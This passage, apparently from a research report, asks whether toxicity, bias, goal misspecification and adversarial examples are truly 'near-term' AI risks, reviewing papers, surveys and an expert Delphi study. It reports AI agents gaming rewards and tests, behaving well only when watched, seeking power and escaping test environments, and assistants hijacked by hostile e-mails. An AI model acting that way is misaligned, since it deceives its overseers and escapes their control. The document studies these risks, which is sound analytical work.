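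The first premise is therefore well supported for toxicity and bias, and for some cases of misspecification. It is safer to say that systems in use are vulnerable to adversarial examples than that these have already harmed many people.

### Do the risks fade as models improve?

If the four risks differed in kind from the dangers of more capable systems, they should fade as models improve, or at least have little to do with what comes later. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue the opposite about misspecified goals. They consider a much more capable model that developers train roughly as they train today's chatbots, with rewards based on fallible human judgement. Their argument has three steps:

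- The model learns to exploit mistakes in its reward. If it also understands that it is in training and how people check its work, it can do so where they are unlikely to notice.
- It learns goals that carry over to new situations. These may differ from what the designers wanted, because the reward only roughly tracked their wishes.
- Many goals are easier to reach with more resources and influence, and harder to reach after being switched off. The model may therefore seek power, and behave well while people are watching.

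The first step describes reward hacking by a better-informed agent. On this account, the boat and the dangerous future system have the same fault but differ in what they can do about it.

Later evidence supports that first step best. Current agents still cheat on tasks, and o3's behaviour came to depend more on what it believed its grader wanted. But these findings mostly concern what models do to earn a reward or pass a test. The third step requires models to have goals that last across many situations, and there is much less evidence for that.

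Critics reply that nobody can safely extrapolate from today's faults. The UK's AI Security Institute found no clear relation between capability and cheating, and some of the most capable agents cheat least. Developers have also changed their methods since 2022, for example by adopting inoculation prompting. These are good reasons to doubt that cheating must grow, but weaker reasons for comfort, because a model that detects when people are checking can also have a low rate of observed cheating.

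AI models have remained vulnerable to adversarial inputs through more than a decade of progress, from misread digits to hijacked e-mail assistants. The harm can grow even if models become harder to fool. For example, if an agent reads 1,000 hostile messages a year and obeys 1% of them, 10 attacks succeed. If a better model obeys only 0.1%, but people give it so much more work that it reads 50,000, 50 attacks succeed. Each attack may also do more damage, because a more useful agent usually has wider permissions.

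By contrast, AI models produce unprovoked abuse much less often than they did in 2020. Of the four risks, toxicity is the one that might prove temporary as well as near-term.

Bias has changed form more than it has declined. Recent models no longer favour white-sounding names in simple hiring tests, but they still rate writers of African American English lower. Bias can also have long-term effects even if AI does not advance. If a company's system makes members of one group 10% less likely to win each promotion, and reaching the top takes five promotions, they are about 41% less likely to get there, since $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. The next system may then be trained on records that show fewer promotions for that group.

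The second premise fits toxic output fairly well, but it fails for goal misspecification and adversarial examples. Both problems could carry over from present systems to more capable ones, though nobody knows how severe they will become.

### Four dimensions instead of one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns About AI*, called the division between immediate and later concerns a mistake. They saw two main links. Technical research on today's systems, such as work to make them robust, may help with later systems. The rules and institutions that governments create for today's problems will also affect how well societies handle later ones. For example, an office set up to collect reports of biased hiring software could one day receive reports of agents that escape from tests. The links aren't guaranteed, since a method that works on a weak model may fail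 on one that understands the method.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, took the distinction itself apart. They found that writers used it for four different questions, sometimes defining "near-term" by one and "long-term" by another:

- **Capabilities:** does the concern involve today's systems or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** are the effects on society immediate, or might they come far in the future?
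- **Certainty:** is the problem well understood or speculative?
- **Extremity:** does the concern cover harms of every size, or mainly the very largest?

Each dimension is a matter of degree. The first two are about time, and the other two are common reasons for choosing what to work on. Placing the four risks on these dimensions takes some judgement, but they clearly don't all have the same position.

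| Risk | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic output | Today's systems, and much simpler ones | Mostly immediate | High | Usually limited for each output, but with a wide reach |
| Biased prediction | Today's systems, and much simpler ones | Immediate, but able to build up over decades | High that it exists, lower on its size in actual use | Serious for individuals, and potentially for whole groups |
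| Goal misspecification | From simple scoring systems to far more capable agents | From immediate to very distant | High for present faults, low for forecasts | From a fondness for goblins to a loss of human control |
| Adversarial examples | From simple classifiers to far more capable agents | Mostly immediate | High that models are vulnerable, lower on how often attackers succeed | Depends on what the system controls |

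Of the four risks, only toxic output is close to the "near-term" end in every respect. Bias is partly a matter of the long-term effects of present systems, which Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers were neglecting. They asked how injustices that current algorithms perpetuate might lead to lasting and irreversible inequality. That question doesn't clearly fit under either "near-term" or "long-term".

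Sorting people into two camps also leads them to misread each other. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe how the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, and the AI researcher Oren Etzioni replied by citing a survey in which experts didn't expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on the systems arriving soon. The real disagreement was over whether working on the problem now is important and possible.

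The label "near-term" accurately describes the capabilities involved, because all four risks arise with systems that people use today, but it is misleading about impacts. "Already present" would be a better name, because it marks when a risk begins without implying when it ends.

### One list, two research fields

The four risks may have no single place in time, and two studies by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh suggest that they don't form a class based on shared researchers and methods either.

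*AI Safety for Everyone* examined whether safety research is mainly about extinction and similar dangers, as public debate often assumes. It searched two academic databases on 1 November 2023, then followed citations from 11 influential papers. It found 2,666 papers in the databases and 117 through citations, kept 383 after screening, and sorted those by their main type of risk. The most common type was noisy or unusual data, followed by a lack of monitoring and system misspecification. Adversarial attacks came sixth of eight. The smallest type, undesirable behaviour, included questions such as what happens when an agent can modify its own code.

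Most of this work concerns practical problems with current systems, so "safety" doesn't simply mean "long-term". But the search method probably exaggerates how much of the work is of this kind. Peer-reviewed databases leave out most preprints and the online forums where people discuss extreme risks at length. The search terms also included words beginning with "robust", which helps explain why robustness to bad data came first. The search ended three years ago, before much of the work on cheating agents described earlier.

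Their second study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compares AI safety with AI ethics across 3,555 papers up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers come from two conferences, and the 1,780 safety papers come from the earlier review, 35 organisations and a number of individual researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew up a list of risks for each field. Of the four risks in this report, discrimination and toxicity are on the ethics list, and system misspecification and adversarial attacks are on the safety list.

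The placement is less neat in detail. "System misspecification" on the safety list covers many kinds of design mistakes, including badly chosen training settings and inflated benchmark scores. Sycophancy is under "lack of control enforcement", and misidentified rewards are under "unsafe exploration". The ethics list includes jailbreaking. Both groups of papers contain little about abuse. The label for bias in automated decisions was applied 843 times, but the label for hate speech and harassment written with language models was applied only once. The ethics collection leaves out language technology conferences, where much research on toxic output appears. The main headings on both lists also come partly from earlier classifications, so they aren't independent evidence of where each risk belongs.

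The study's best-known figure is that 95.4% of papers do not engage with the other field. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each available paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it discusses the other field's positions and, separately, on how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Papers that scored below 3 on both counted as disengaged. Of the other 163 papers, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side without much discussion, 59 connected them, and 32 attacked the other field's approach. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be in this last group.

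About 21% of ethics papers and 34% of safety papers mentioned the other field but still counted as disengaged. Disengagement isn't always a fault, because a paper on mortgage decisions has little reason to discuss runaway agents. But none of the 59 connecting papers worked on robustness and resistance to attack, compared with about 20% of the disengaged ones. Researchers who connect the fields mostly discuss values and governance. Bias caused by hostile input, the empty cell in the earlier grid, is the kind of problem that researchers in both fields could overlook.

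When the researchers rated a sample of papers themselves, they agreed only moderately with the model's scores, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings, so the later figures don't measure independent agreement. Because the majority is so large, moderate scoring errors wouldn't change the overall finding, but they could easily change the sizes of the small groups. The study also assumes that there are two fields, and sets aside work on "sociotechnical safety" that tries to combine them.

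### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harm?

The claim that these four risks deserve priority has provoked the most hostility. Critics of long-term work say that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote one who called such worries "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Part of the argument is that present harms are more certain. The AI researcher Andrew Ng said he didn't worry about advanced AI for "the same reason I don't worry about overpopulation on Mars", because nobody can work productively on a problem so remote. Some ethics papers add that people who fear losing control of AI credit it with abilities that deployed systems often lack, but this objection has become weaker as agents have begun to break out of test environments.

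Some people think that attention to present harms crowds out attention to larger ones. They compare harms by multiplying size by probability. A 1 in 1,000 chance of an event that kills ten million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, which is a larger harm than most that AI causes today. But the probability is a guess, and if the true figure were 1 in a million, the expected deaths would fall to ten. The calculation also leaves out whether work on a risk would reduce it. An hour of work that reliably removes a small harm may do more good than an hour that probably has no effect on a great one.

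Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. They ran three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Throughout, participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

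This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction claim, in which worry about one danger displaces worry about another, though reading a few headlines may not have the same effect as years of coverage. It doesn't show whether warnings of extinction divert money or political effort. A person can worry about two things at once, but a research grant can pay for only one project, and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. Testing for this kind of diversion would require following budgets and legislation.

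Researchers working on goal misspecification and adversarial examples don't always have to choose between near-term and longer-term risks. A better way to catch reward hacking helps with today's coding agents and might help with future ones. The same might be true of stricter limits on what an agent may do after reading a stranger's e-mail. But a team that reduces toxic output does compete for staff with one that studies how to contain a highly capable model.

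### What 272 experts considered most severe

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, compared present and future dangers on a single scale. They used the Delphi method, in which experts rate anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their ratings. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The ratings covered the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository, and each expert rated only the risks they knew about.

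For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. They did this for two futures, one in which organisations carry on as now and one in which they take practical, cost-effective precautions. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity in the first future, plus the subdomain that includes reward hacking.

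| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |

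None of the four risks is in the top five. All 272 experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most, and the five most frequent choices again included none of the four. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%. The panel gives little support to putting the four before everything else, but it did not dismiss them. One expert put 70% on "substantial" and 30% on "severe" harm from discrimination, because systems for hiring, credit and healthcare are spreading without adequate safeguards.

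That answer also shows a problem with the averages. Its average severity is $0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 4 = 3.3$. A hypothetical risk with a 75% chance of minor harm and a 25% chance of catastrophe would rank lower, with an average of $0.75 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 5 = 2.75$. The levels on the scale are equally spaced, but "substantial" covers at most 99 deaths and "catastrophic" begins at a million. A ranking by average severity therefore favours moderate, nearly certain harms, yet the four risks still missed the top five.

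The probabilities call for caution. The experts were specialists in AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. Participants in forecasting tournaments that used a much stricter threshold, about 800 million deaths, gave estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The panel gave all 24 risks, including toxic content, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even with precautions. One expert considered a catastrophe from toxic content alone unlikely within five years, but others may have been thinking of a general collapse of trust, which the scale also counts as a catastrophe. Different experts also rated different risks, with 58 claiming knowledge of toxic content and 125 of AI that pursues its own goals.

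The study covered danger but not how well any remedy works, so it doesn't show where more money or time would do the most good. It does weaken the "near-term" label, because all its estimates run only to September 2030. If the experts are even roughly right, the dangers that people call long-term could arrive within the same few years as the next round of hiring software, so timing would not distinguish them from toxicity, bias, goal misspecification and adversarial examples.
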